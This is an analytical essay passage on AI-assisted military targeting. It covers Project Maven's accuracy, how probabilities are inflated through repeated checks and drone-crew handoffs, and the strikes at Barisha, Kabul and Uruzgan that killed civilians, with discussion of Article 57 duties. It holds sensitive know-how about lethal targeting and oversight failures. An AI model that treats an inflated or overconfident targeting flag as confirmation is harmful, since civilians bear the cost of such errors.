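The 87% holds only if errors in the second look are independent of errors in the first. Suppose the flag came from a five-year-old database entry that lists the warehouse as a rocket depot. If an analyst "confirms" the flag with a report that draws on the same entry, the report adds no new evidence, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 27%.

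Partial overlap weakens confirmation nearly as much. If the second look repeats the first answer half the time and is independent the other half, confirmation raises the probability to only about 40%.

People can easily review the same evidence again without adding a new source. A former analyst writing in War on the Rocks regretted spending much of the job watching hours of drone footage that at least two other people had already watched, then pasting screenshots into PowerPoint. Another viewer may catch something the others missed, but only if the camera recorded it. In the fictional strike that Airwars describes, a text message and several social media posts seem to support each other. The analyst cannot read the language and has relied on automatic translation for all of them, so one weakness in the translation software could affect every clue.

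A second source is more useful if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for a system that automatically compares military databases with public services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. Public maps also contain mistakes, but seldom the same ones as an old military database.

Manson told Hendrix that judging whether the military vets its targets adequately would require it to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses. The source count would be useful if it counted separate origins rather than files. Finding enough time to check targets is the harder problem. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check is eroding. Ten minutes of independent checking for each of 5,000 targets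 would take 833 hours of work a day, or about 35 people on duty around the clock.

### How accurate are real detectors?

Published accuracy figures are scarce and measure different things. In December 2017, after a week of combat trials in the Middle East, Maven's first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports much worse results from the early deployment in Somalia. Special operations troops there at first disconnected the software because they found it useless. It later detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

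Those two accounts could both be true. The imaginary detector in the table sorts 95% of all vehicles correctly, yet 73% of its flags are wrong. An accuracy figure therefore helps an operator little unless the operator also knows what the testers counted and how common real targets were in the test.

A high confidence score is no reason for an operator to skip a second look, particularly when the camera angle or the weather is unusual. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described an experimental program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle. When it then received data from a sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the program was 90% confident in its answers. Simpson blamed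 the training data.

According to figures published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* cites American officials who said Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in some conditions. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the software in late 2026.

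Software can also spot people faster than an analyst can. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a man in a video feed. When staff tested Maven on the same feed, it detected him in less than a second. A detector might therefore be most useful as a second check, searching for people near a target that a human has already chosen.

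### What is another look worth?

Investigating further is worthwhile when the result could change the decision and the delay would do less harm than the errors it prevents. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If the commander would strike the truck whatever the next picture showed, even a sharp picture has no value for that decision.

When a flag is only 27% likely to be right, the choice to investigate is easy. A strike would hit a harmless vehicle nearly three times out of four, so the realistic alternative is to drop the matter, and looking takes little more than the camera's time.

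Once the evidence is strong, investigating further can be worse than acting. Of the 187 vehicles that passed both looks, 162 are rocket carriers and 25 are harmless. If a commander considers one wrongful strike as bad as two escaped rocket carriers, striking all 187 would be as bad as letting 50 escape. A third independent look would wrongly clear 16 rocket carriers and leave about one harmless vehicle on the list, which together would be as bad as 18 escapes. That is 32 fewer than striking immediately, provided that no vehicles left in the meantime. But if more than about a fifth of the 146 remaining rocket carriers got away during the third look, it would do more harm than good.

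The result depends heavily on how many escapes the commander considers as bad as one wrongful strike. If the number were ten, striking all 187 vehicles would be as bad as 250 escapes, which is worse than letting every rocket carrier go. But failing to stop a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded shelter would be far worse than an ordinary escape. Nobody in a command post knows these quantities precisely, and the law requires feasible checks however the commander weighs the two errors. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the operator should ask how strong the case already is, what the next look could reveal, and what will happen during the wait.

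Deptula, the retired general, led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan and saw the harm that waiting can do. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb at the time. The restrictions led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" Deptula asked. But he also said that policy, not a lack of intelligence, held up decisions. Waiting for permission in this way adds no information unless someone uses the time to learn more about the target.

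Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, gave the magazine an example of a useful delay. In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s over an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions. The rules allowed him to drop 500-pound bombs on the buildings, but he feared for the civilians around them. He could also see that no vehicles were exploding, and the fire didn't seem to be killing anyone. He held off, and 15 minutes later a gunship arrived and destroyed the firing positions with more suitable weapons. If the convoy had been burning, waiting that long might have been too dangerous.

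### Barisha, 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was trained on his compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle people had missed and the ground commander then called in an attack. The strikes killed two men in a van, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

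The American military concluded in 2020 that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots, and Central Command later called the allegations of civilian casualties "not credible". The fullest public evidence comes from a redacted copy of the military's report, which NPR obtained for *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). In 2024, Central Command told NPR that a second review was "nearing the end". According to Shabibi, the military never released the results.

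Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but the troops had very little time to find out who was in it. The van turned towards them when it was about 344 metres away, at a junction where American forces had engaged combatants moments before. It drove another 165 metres before an aircraft fired across its path. Covering that distance would have taken about 25 seconds at 15 miles per hour, a deliberately low speed that NPR uses in its own estimate. A commander with troops on the ground could reasonably have been afraid to wait longer.

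The warning shots were the closest thing to an investigation. They landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, which by NPR's estimate gave the driver two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. Such a test is informative only if an innocent driver would respond differently from an attacker. With so little time, both would probably have kept moving, so the van's failure to stop was very weak evidence of hostility. Shots fired when the van first turned would have been a better test. The military's report also describes two earlier volleys near the village, meant to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat told NPR he and his friends saw no such warning.

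Later inquiry did little to settle whether the men were combatants. A pilot had taken a secondary explosion as a sign of weapons in the van, but the military could not establish afterwards what had exploded. Officials first suggested that someone in the van had fired at the helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that this had not happened. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the military considered the men combatants, if the intelligence supported it, but Central Command found no record that anyone produced one. The military's public case therefore rests on a judgment that troops made within seconds in the dark. This does not prove that the men were civilians, although the Zomia Center, which represents Barakat, has receipts for olives he transported in the preceding days.

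### Kabul, 2021

In Kabul, American forces had hours to investigate and still struck the wrong car. On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at the city's airport killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians, a strike cell followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. According to General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, as many as six Reapers were watching a compound he linked to the local branch of Islamic State when the car stopped there in the morning (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Over the previous 36 hours, leaders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Some of it conflicted, but a white Corolla came up repeatedly.

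At 4:53 that afternoon, a missile hit the car in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. It killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but also said his forces had no time to develop a "pattern of life", a picture of someone's normal routine. Both statements can be true, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but too short to learn its driver's routine.

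During those hours, the strike cell kept finding support for what it already believed. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* lists the main misreadings. Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag, and intelligence had linked such a bag to the airport bombing. He filled containers with water because the supply at his home was unreliable, and the cell mistook them for explosives. He stopped at the aid organisation's office, which the cell apparently did not recognise. His car, a Corolla, was weak evidence because Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan.

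A hypothetical calculation shows how such errors build up. Suppose the chance that the car is a threat starts at 1%, and analysts see six things that they consider three times as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. The six likelihood ratios of 3 multiply to 729, which raises the probability to 88%. But if an aid worker would do all six things as often as a bomber, each ratio is really 1, and after eight hours the probability is still 1%. More drones would not have changed that, because they would have supplied more views of the same ambiguous acts to people who started from the same assumption.

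Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, similarly told reporters that confirmation bias had played a part. Stars and Stripes (2021) explains this as interpreting information to support one assumption without considering alternatives. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, Said thought the failure probably occurred in connecting the intelligence to "that house and that car". Nobody ever found the Corolla that the intelligence referred to.

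Some of the missing evidence was close at hand. Said's team found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though he said this was "100% not obvious" and a viewer would have had to be looking for it. Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts elsewhere had indications of children at the site but could not get word to the operators in time. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* describes documents that include an account from a witness who heard of possible civilian casualties about 20 minutes after the strike.

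Said found no violation of the law and judged the cell's conclusion "not unreasonable" given the information it had. Human Rights Watch (2021) disagreed, citing compelling evidence that the team had not taken all feasible steps. Whether the cell should have investigated further depends largely on whether it could have waited. The missile struck two minutes after the car parked, and McKenzie feared that the car could reach the airport in moments. He also argued, fairly, that hitting a stationary car reduced the danger to civilians, since a strike on a moving car in the street could have killed passers-by. But the car had just driven into a family's courtyard, so different people were now at risk and the cell needed to check again who was there.

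The strike did not involve Maven. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team said AI would have saved the ten civilians and blamed Google's resistance to the project for delaying it. Software that quickly spots people might have found the children, but it is much less likely to have corrected the belief that Ahmadi was a bomber, because correctly labeling an object as a container would not show that it held water.

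Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information, and a review of how strike cells check for civilians. Just Security calls red-teaming, in which some staff are assigned to argue against the prevailing view, a basic precaution that the military should have adopted long before. One simple version would be to give an analyst the footage without the threat reports and ask what the driver seems to be doing. The analyst might still be wrong, but the reports would not have primed them to look for a bomber.

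## What changes when a target is handed off to a remotely piloted aircraft?

A handoff passes the truck to the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft, who have not yet formed a view of it. The aircraft puts a camera over the truck, possibly for hours, and perhaps a missile within range. An operator who can't tell whether the truck carries rockets or flour can send the aircraft without deciding between a closer look and an attack, which makes a handoff the middle option. The same flight can serve either purpose, and someone can change the purpose later by radio.

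Air Force descriptions of the Reaper differ on which purpose comes first. The 178th Wing's fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper*, puts attacking short-notice targets first and collecting intelligence second. Airman Magazine's *Airframe* has almost the same sentence with the two jobs swapped.

In an air operations centre, one team lists targets to strike and another lists places to watch. Gustafson (2021), in *Flexible Employment of Multirole Assets*, found no formal way to plan both jobs for one aircraft on a single flight, or to tell whether a target on one list mattered more than a target on the other. He proposes merging the two processes and using AI to help assign aircraft, so that a Reaper could bomb one target and then watch another.

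Aircraft change missions in mid-flight anyway. In October 2009 a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, left Kandahar on a reconnaissance mission, and its crew then received orders to support troops under attack, according to a U.S. Air Force accident report. That flexibility can save soldiers' lives, but a crew that set out to learn what the truck was carrying could end up preparing to destroy it without anyone having asked what the crew had found. Requiring a separate request for a strike is less efficient, but it gives someone a chance to ask what the crew found before the strike is approved.

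### Who receives the truck

The pilot, who commands the mission, and the sensor operator work together at a ground station that may be thousands of miles from the aircraft. A mission coordinator joins them "when required", according to Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. The coordinator handles intelligence and may read incoming text messages aloud to the other two.

Many other people support the crew. Image analysts, or "screeners", may watch the same video from another base and tell the crew what they notice. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported an Air Force estimate that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people.

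If the aircraft is supporting troops, the crew talks mainly to a joint terminal attack controller, the person who directs aircraft on behalf of a ground commander. *Cleared hot*, an Air Force article by Thompson, describes what happens when a target turns up during a flight. The crew reports it to the controller. The ground commander works with a targeting specialist on the collateral damage estimate and with a military lawyer, then seeks approval from the first one-star general in the chain of command. The controller gives the pilot instructions for the attack only after that approval. The process can take a few minutes or several hours.

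One officer Thompson interviewed presents the aircraft's endurance as a safeguard, because a crew can watch for a long time, "ensuring the target is hostile". He probably meant checking whether it is, but taken literally, the phrase describes a crew looking only for confirmation that the target is hostile. What the sender tells the crew can push them towards that conclusion.

### What should travel with the truck

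A crew that receives only coordinates and a label has to guess the rest. A full handoff would include six things, illustrated here with invented details.

| What to pass on | For the truck | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Location and time | East side of the warehouse, seen at 10:42 | The crew finds a different truck |
| What the sensor showed | A flatbed with a long, covered load | The crew gets a conclusion it can't check |
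| How sure the software was | 27% likely to be a rocket carrier | The crew supplies its own figure |
| Sources | One satellite image, which nobody has confirmed | The crew counts the same image twice |
| What remains unknown | The cargo, the driver, who is in the warehouse | The crew doesn't know what to look for |
| The task | Watch and report, with no strike in preparation | The crew looks for grounds to attack |

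The confidence score needs its own label. Software might show a score of 90% for the same flag, and a crew that sees it will reasonably think the matter is nearly settled.

The task also needs a time limit, or at least a rule that a new purpose requires a new message. Otherwise "watch and report" can turn into "prepare a strike" while everyone still relies on a description written when the plan was only to watch.

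### How 27% becomes "hostile"

Suppose the software labels the truck "possibly military, 27%". The operator types "possible military truck" into a chat window, leaving out the number because it seems needlessly precise. The coordinator reads this aloud as "military truck by the warehouse". The pilot then asks the sensor operator to find "the hostile vehicle".

Each person in this chain only shortened a message under pressure, and nobody lied. But the crew now believes the object is hostile, which no one before them had concluded. "Military" describes a kind of object, while "hostile" is a judgment that can justify an attack.

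The change affects how the crew interprets what it sees next. Suppose the description "hostile vehicle" leads the crew to start with a probability of 90% instead of 27%, and its camera check has the same error rates as the second look described earlier. If the check finds no sign of rockets, the probability should fall from 27% to about 4%, which is low enough to send the aircraft elsewhere. If the crew starts at 90%, its estimate falls only to 49%, and it would probably keep circling.

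Ambiguous evidence causes a similar error. If two men run to the truck, and a rocket crew is twice as likely to do that as bakers are, the probability that they are a rocket crew should rise from 27% to 42%. The misinformed aircraft crew would put it at 95%.

The error can then return to the operator. If the pilot radios that the hostile vehicle is still beside the warehouse, the operator may take "hostile" as confirmation from a second team, when the pilot was only repeating the operator's own message in stronger words.

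### Who is responsible for what

Before the handoff, the sender is responsible for giving the crew accurate information, including any doubts. During it, the crew should repeat the target and the task back, and the sender should keep watching until both are sure they are looking at the same truck. Afterwards, the sender is still responsible for sending the crew corrections. If someone discovers that a bakery rents the warehouse, the sender has to tell the crew, even though the truck is now officially the crew's responsibility.

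The crew is responsible for making its own identification, and finding the truck the sender described is not enough. It must report evidence against the identification as readily as evidence for it, say when it can't tell, and refuse to release a weapon if the conditions for the attack no longer hold. The approval authority remains responsible for any strike but can judge only the information the others pass on.

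This division allows each party to rely on another. In the Uruzgan case described below, the Predator's pilot wondered how the possible presence of children would affect the decision to strike, then told his crew he was "not worried from our standpoint so much", because the decision belonged to the ground commander. He was right about that, but the commander couldn't see the vehicles and depended on the crew to tell him who was in them.

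Refusing is also easier when a clear rule requires it. The controller in the same case told investigators that he would have had to refuse an order to attack a listed senior Taliban figure without higher approval, a rule that anyone can check. A sensor operator who thinks a shape looks rather small has no such rule to cite and has to contradict colleagues who sound certain.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

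On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, after a Predator crew had watched them for more than three hours. The attack killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The operation involved no targeting software, but the case matters because the public can read an official transcript of what the people involved told each other. Cloud, Moore and Welsh published it as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) after a Freedom of Information request.

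A dozen American special forces soldiers and about 30 Afghan troops and police landed near the village of Khod before dawn to look for a bomb factory. They intercepted radio messages about Taliban fighters gathering to attack them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed vehicles moving a few miles to the north. The passengers were shopkeepers, students, patients and families who had agreed to travel together through a dangerous area, as The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* recounts.

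Within a minute or so of hearing about the vehicles, the ground controller told the gunship crew that they were "bad" and that it would take work to get enough to engage. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, points out that the vehicles' only connection to the intercepted messages was that they were in the same area.

The gunship's crew couldn't see whether the passengers were armed, so they suggested bringing in the Predator, which had a better camera. The controller agreed and asked the Predator's crew to look for weapons. That crew, in Nevada, had been listening, so they received a conclusion along with a location, and their task was to find the missing evidence for that conclusion.

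Within about five minutes, the Predator's pilot reported "definite tactical movement", although he could not identify any weapons. According to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay that draws on the investigation file, he later told investigators that the talk of tactical manoeuvre had begun with the gunship. So the controller was hearing a description that was already in use before the Predator arrived, now apparently confirmed by a second aircraft.

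#### The children

At 5:36 the screeners, who were watching from Florida, reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and soon afterwards two. The sensor operator swore and said he didn't think there would be children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. He passed the report on, but as two "possible" children. According to the essay, the screeners' messages contained no such qualification when an intelligence sergeant later read them to investigators.

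Two hours later the pilot again mentioned two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. Without checking with the screeners, the sensor operator estimated that they were about 12, and the pilot told the controller they were probably in their early teens. The screeners then agreed, and soon revised their report to a single adolescent. The controller replied that an armed 12- or 13-year-old was just as dangerous, though nobody had reported seeing a child with a weapon.

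Village elders later said that the dead included two boys, aged three and four. The screeners' first report was therefore closer to the truth than their last, and they had helped to weaken their own warning. They had also agreed with the crew that some passengers were carrying rifles, but there were no weapons in the vehicles.

#### The other messages

At 5:34 the crew had reported a possible rifle. Two minutes later, staff at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar logged a message from the ground commander that the Predator crew had positively identified 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. The three vehicles held little more than 30 people. The log has no entries for the next two hours. An inexperienced captain was on duty, and his senior officers were asleep.

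The ground commander also asked for helicopters as a precaution. By the time this request had passed through several headquarters, the helicopter crews understood it as an emergency. Their lieutenant radioed that he was responding to two or three trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban, although no one had seen a heavy weapon.

Shortly before seven, two jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from the direct route to Khod. The controller wondered whether they were trying to flank his team or avoid it. The screeners plotted the route on a digital map and saw that the vehicles had passed every road that would have taken them around to the soldiers. They wrote to the Predator crew that the convoy was too far to be flanking. The coordinator answered that the jets had probably spooked the drivers. The screeners had no radio link to the controller, and nobody told him what they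 thought.

The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the Americans first noticed them and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters fired. The ground commander estimated that the vehicles could have reached his men in 15 to 20 minutes, while one helicopter pilot thought it would have taken about three hours.

A military lawyer arrived at the Kandahar headquarters just after eight, asked for the distance and watched the video. He advised that he saw no hostile act or intent, and that the likely presence of children was another reason for caution. His commander decided to have helicopters stop the vehicles and search them. To tell the ground commander, staff would have had to text the Predator crew, who would radio the controller, who would ask the ground commander to switch on his satellite phone. The ground commander, who didn't know about these discussions, judged the threat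 imminent and cleared the helicopters to attack. They fired at about 8:46.

#### What the investigators concluded

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes his finding that the crew "deprived the ground commander of vital information". McHale praised the ground commander for waiting several hours, but concluded that the crew's inaccurate reports and the command posts' poor analysis had wasted that time. General Stanley McChrystal, commander of the NATO forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

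It is fair to criticize the crew for keeping the flanking message from the controller. The criticism about the children is less convincing, because the pilot mentioned them to the controller at least twice. McHale's report condemned how the pilot softened the screeners' words. But Holder notes that the report barely examined what the controller did next, when he began asking whether the children were old enough to fight, and called him "the most mature voice on the radio".

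### Do crews look again, or inherit the belief?

The Predator crew watched the vehicles closely, but only for proof that the passengers were fighters. When the camera showed cold patches on people's chests and no rifles, the pilot concluded that they had wrapped their weapons in their clothes. When they got out to pray, the sensor operator treated that as something the Taliban do. Holder found nobody in the transcript suggesting that the passengers might be civilians. He argues that the crew had little reason to ask who the people were because they were trying to meet the conditions for a strike they already wanted, though he doesn't accuse them of lying.

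The pilot told investigators that assuming the vehicles might be flanking was the "most conservative call" because it kept the soldiers on the ground safe. If the convoy had been what he thought it was, playing down the danger could have led to American and Afghan deaths. His reasoning supports warning the soldiers about a possible attack, but not withholding the screeners' view, since the ground commander could have heard both.

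Other people watching the same video formed their own view, including the screeners, the lawyer and an officer in Kandahar who arranged air support. The officer thought the vehicles were now simply travelling and suggested following them to see where they went. The lawyer and the screeners had each checked the distance or the route before deciding what the movement meant. A colonel at Bagram, who pressed Kandahar for a strike, watched the video without consulting a map. He told investigators that "in my head they have gotten closer", when they had moved away.

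This is a single case, and Holder acknowledges that no comparable record of another drone operation exists. Kabul in 2021 shows a similar pattern, but both strikes were investigated because they killed civilians. No similar investigation follows when a crew takes a second look, decides that a truck is harmless and flies away. The evidence therefore shows that a crew can inherit a belief and keep it for hours, but not how often this happens.

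Senders can make it less likely by asking about flour as well as rockets, so that a report of flour sacks counts as a successful answer rather than a failure to find rockets.

### What an automated handoff would fix

Software could have prevented several of the failures in Uruzgan. It could have shown the screeners' message to the ground controller and the Predator crew at the same time, calculated the distance to Khod every minute, kept the word "precaution" attached to the request for helicopters, and alerted the sleeping officers. In the truck's case, it would show everyone who opened the file the same "27%".

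The record would have to keep old entries as well as new ones. If a display held only the latest label, "one adolescent" would have replaced "two children", and someone joining at eight o'clock would have seen no sign of a dispute. If the original report stayed beside each revision, with the name of the person who changed it and the reason, a commander could see that the warning had weakened even though the video had not become clearer.

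But a system that copies messages accurately will also spread bad judgments. It would have sent the controller's early judgment to every screen within seconds, with a time and a source attached. People can also overlook information that is displayed. The colonel at Bagram admitted that he had missed an icon in the corner of the Predator's video showing the direction of travel.

The armed force has to decide in advance whose reading should prevail when a crew and its screeners disagree, because software can't settle that either. One reasonable rule would be to send any unresolved disagreement about civilians to the approval authority in the words of the person who raised it. The crew could add its own view but not edit the warning. This would take time, and when troops really are under fire, a commander might have to act before reading the warning.

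After investigating, McHale recommended that the American military standardise its terms. That would help because a word like "flanking" includes a guess about intent, unlike "heading west". McHale also wanted to abolish "military-aged male", because people had come to hear it as "enemy". But a fixed menu of terms could just as easily include such guesses. If the only choices for a vehicle were "hostile" and "friendly", the operator could not describe the truck accurately.

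Automation can also remove the human sender. FlightGlobal reported that General Atomics, the Reaper's maker, flew one in 2020 with Agile Condor, a pod whose computer can find and track possible targets and propose them to people. The pod saves bandwidth by sending selected data and notifying operators when it detects something of interest. A crew could receive a flag from its own aircraft within seconds, but it would have no colleague to ask what prompted the flag and might not have footage of what the truck was doing beforehand. If the pod's software had been trained on the same kind of images as the program that first flagged the truck, a second flag would add little evidence that the first was correct.

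## What must be checked before a strike, and who may approve it?

Suppose the aircraft's crew reports long tubes under the truck's cover, and the operator asks for a strike. Even if the crew is right, staff have to determine whether the law allows an attack on the truck, whom it would harm, and whether a safer method exists. Most of these checks reflect Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

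### Article 57 and the meaning of "feasible"

Article 57 opens with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) reads this duty as broader than the rest of the article, because it covers troop movements and other preparations as well as attacks. On that reading, it probably covers sending an armed aircraft to circle over a town.

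The other duties apply the principles of proportionality and precaution to attacks. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and not attack if they expect excessive harm. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or specially protected, or if the harm would be excessive. They must give effective warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

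The words "plan or decide upon" clearly cover the commander who approves a strike and the staff who prepare it. They apply less clearly to an operator who only nominated the truck with a click. Quéguiner nevertheless finds people responsible at every stage. Intelligence staff are responsible for unreliable information, and commanders are responsible if they had reliable information but still decided wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. The duty to cancel a strike is not limited to those who "plan or decide upon" it, so it also applies to the pilot.

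The treaty's negotiators could not agree on a definition of "feasible". *Feasible precautions during urban attacks* (Griffiths, 2021) reports that several states, including Belgium, Canada and the United Kingdom, later declared that the word means what is practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. An army without drones therefore doesn't break the law by not using one, but Griffiths adds that it must still consider other ways to check, such as sending soldiers to look.

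Armies with better means of checking a target have to check more. If staff can open live video of the warehouse, last week's satellite pictures and a register of local businesses in a few clicks, they will struggle to argue that looking at them was not feasible. Algeria declared that a decision should be judged by the information and means available when it was made, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. That protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but information in a file that nobody opened arguably counts as available.

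### What the United States accepts

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as law.

American doctrine contains most of the duties in Article 57. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the armed forces' shared guidance on targeting, treats proportionality, precautions, warnings and the cancellation of unlawful attacks as requirements of the law of war. One exception is the duty to choose, among targets offering a similar military advantage, the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. The United States entered a reservation when NATO (2016) put similar wording into its targeting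 doctrine, which suggests that it does not accept this rule as customary law, though Quéguiner considers the rule binding.

The American position on doubtful cases changed in 2023. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual had previously included a concern that presuming people to be civilians could put civilians at greater risk. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The Department of Defense called this a legal duty. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, as Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports. An operator must therefore treat an unidentified truck as civilian, even without evidence that it is being used for civilian purposes.

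### Identification and military purpose

The analyst is responsible for assessing what the evidence shows about the truck, and the regional command for setting the standard of identification. Software can supply matching images, radio signals and the positions of friendly vehicles, but a person still has to judge whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea of a single threshold at which a target becomes "certain enough". A minimum score in the software could keep weak cases off a commander's list, but it couldn't establish that a case above the minimum was strong enough. Quéguiner writes that bombing on mere suspicion is unlawful and that attackers in doubt must get more information. He criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, for which planners reportedly had good evidence that a senior figure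 was in a building but didn't know for certain who it was.

The target must also have a military purpose. Under the treaty's definition, which American doctrine repeats, an object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The warehouse can be a military objective while rocket crews sleep there, but it may stop being one if they leave for good, even though it looks the same from above.

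Operations staff are responsible for this check, which doctrine calls validation. They confirm that attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. According to American guidance quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, "not all entities in the battlespace are valid targets". Software can link a target to an objective in the plan, but a person has to judge whether destroying it today would still help achieve that objective.

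Allies may also disagree about whether an object is a valid target. The United States includes objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as well as those used in fighting, although the treaty does not mention "war-sustaining" objects. The United States also reserved its position on the definitions of "target" and "distinction" in *AJP-3.9*, a later version of NATO's doctrine. Countries that share targeting software therefore need to know whose definition was used to label a target "valid".

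### The no-strike list and the age of its entries

The regional commander approves the no-strike list and should appoint one coordinator to manage it, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which also has a 2021 edition. The list's most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship and refugee camps. A second category includes homes, markets and places that store food for civilians.

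Staff can start a list by searching a military database for the codes that mark such buildings, but the search finds only what someone has already entered. Without a target list or search area to guide them, staff start with the national and regional capitals, then move to progressively smaller cities, leaving places with 20,000 people or fewer until last. If the truck is in a small town, an empty search result may mean only that nobody has catalogued the town yet.

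Under the 2015 instruction, commands are to use imagery no more than 90 days old when they estimate collateral damage. A senior commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. According to a footnote, however, this limit does not set a schedule for updating the database. A week-old image of the warehouse roof may therefore appear beside a ten-year-old database entry that calls the building a rocket depot.

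Software can compare a target with the latest list, show the date of each entry and alert staff to conflicts, but it can't reliably tell from an image of a depot's roof whether a bakery now stores supplies there. The coordinator has to make sure somebody finds out, perhaps by asking aid agencies or people who know the town.

The instruction makes it easier to add protection than to remove it. A command may list an unverified site immediately if it seems to be at risk. Normally, only the regional commander or a chosen representative can remove a site, and staff must record the time and the reason. This makes sense because removing a building by mistake may kill the people inside, a worse outcome than letting an enemy escape from a building that should not have been protected. The instruction allows exceptions for urgent strikes on sites with confirmed military use and for troops under fire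 from a protected building.

### Estimating the harm to civilians

A trained analyst prepares the collateral damage estimate, using weapons tests, observations from combat, computer models and tables of population density. Software can do the calculations quickly and compare weapons, but the analyst is responsible for the inputs and for telling the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties. The Joint Chiefs' instruction warns both of them against treating the values as "ground truth". It also describes the estimates as perishable, since one made for an empty street is of little use once a market opens there.

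The estimate also depends on correct identification, which is not mainly the collateral damage analyst's responsibility. In the earlier example, 187 vehicles passed two checks, but 25 were harmless. If each harmless vehicle held two people, striking all 187 would kill 50 civilians, even if every estimate correctly predicted that nobody nearby would be hurt.

### Why a casualty number cannot settle proportionality

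Judging proportionality means comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and there is no fixed formula for doing so. Suppose an attack on the truck would probably kill three bystanders. If the truck is about to fire rockets at a crowded shelter, a commander might reasonably decide that this harm is not excessive. If the truck has broken down and has no rockets left, the same three deaths would be much harder to justify.

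Very different risks can also have the same average. An attack certain to kill one civilian and an attack with a 2% chance of killing 50 both have an expected toll of one, so a commander who sees only that figure cannot tell them apart. A forecast of deaths leaves out injuries and damage to civilian property, which the legal test includes.

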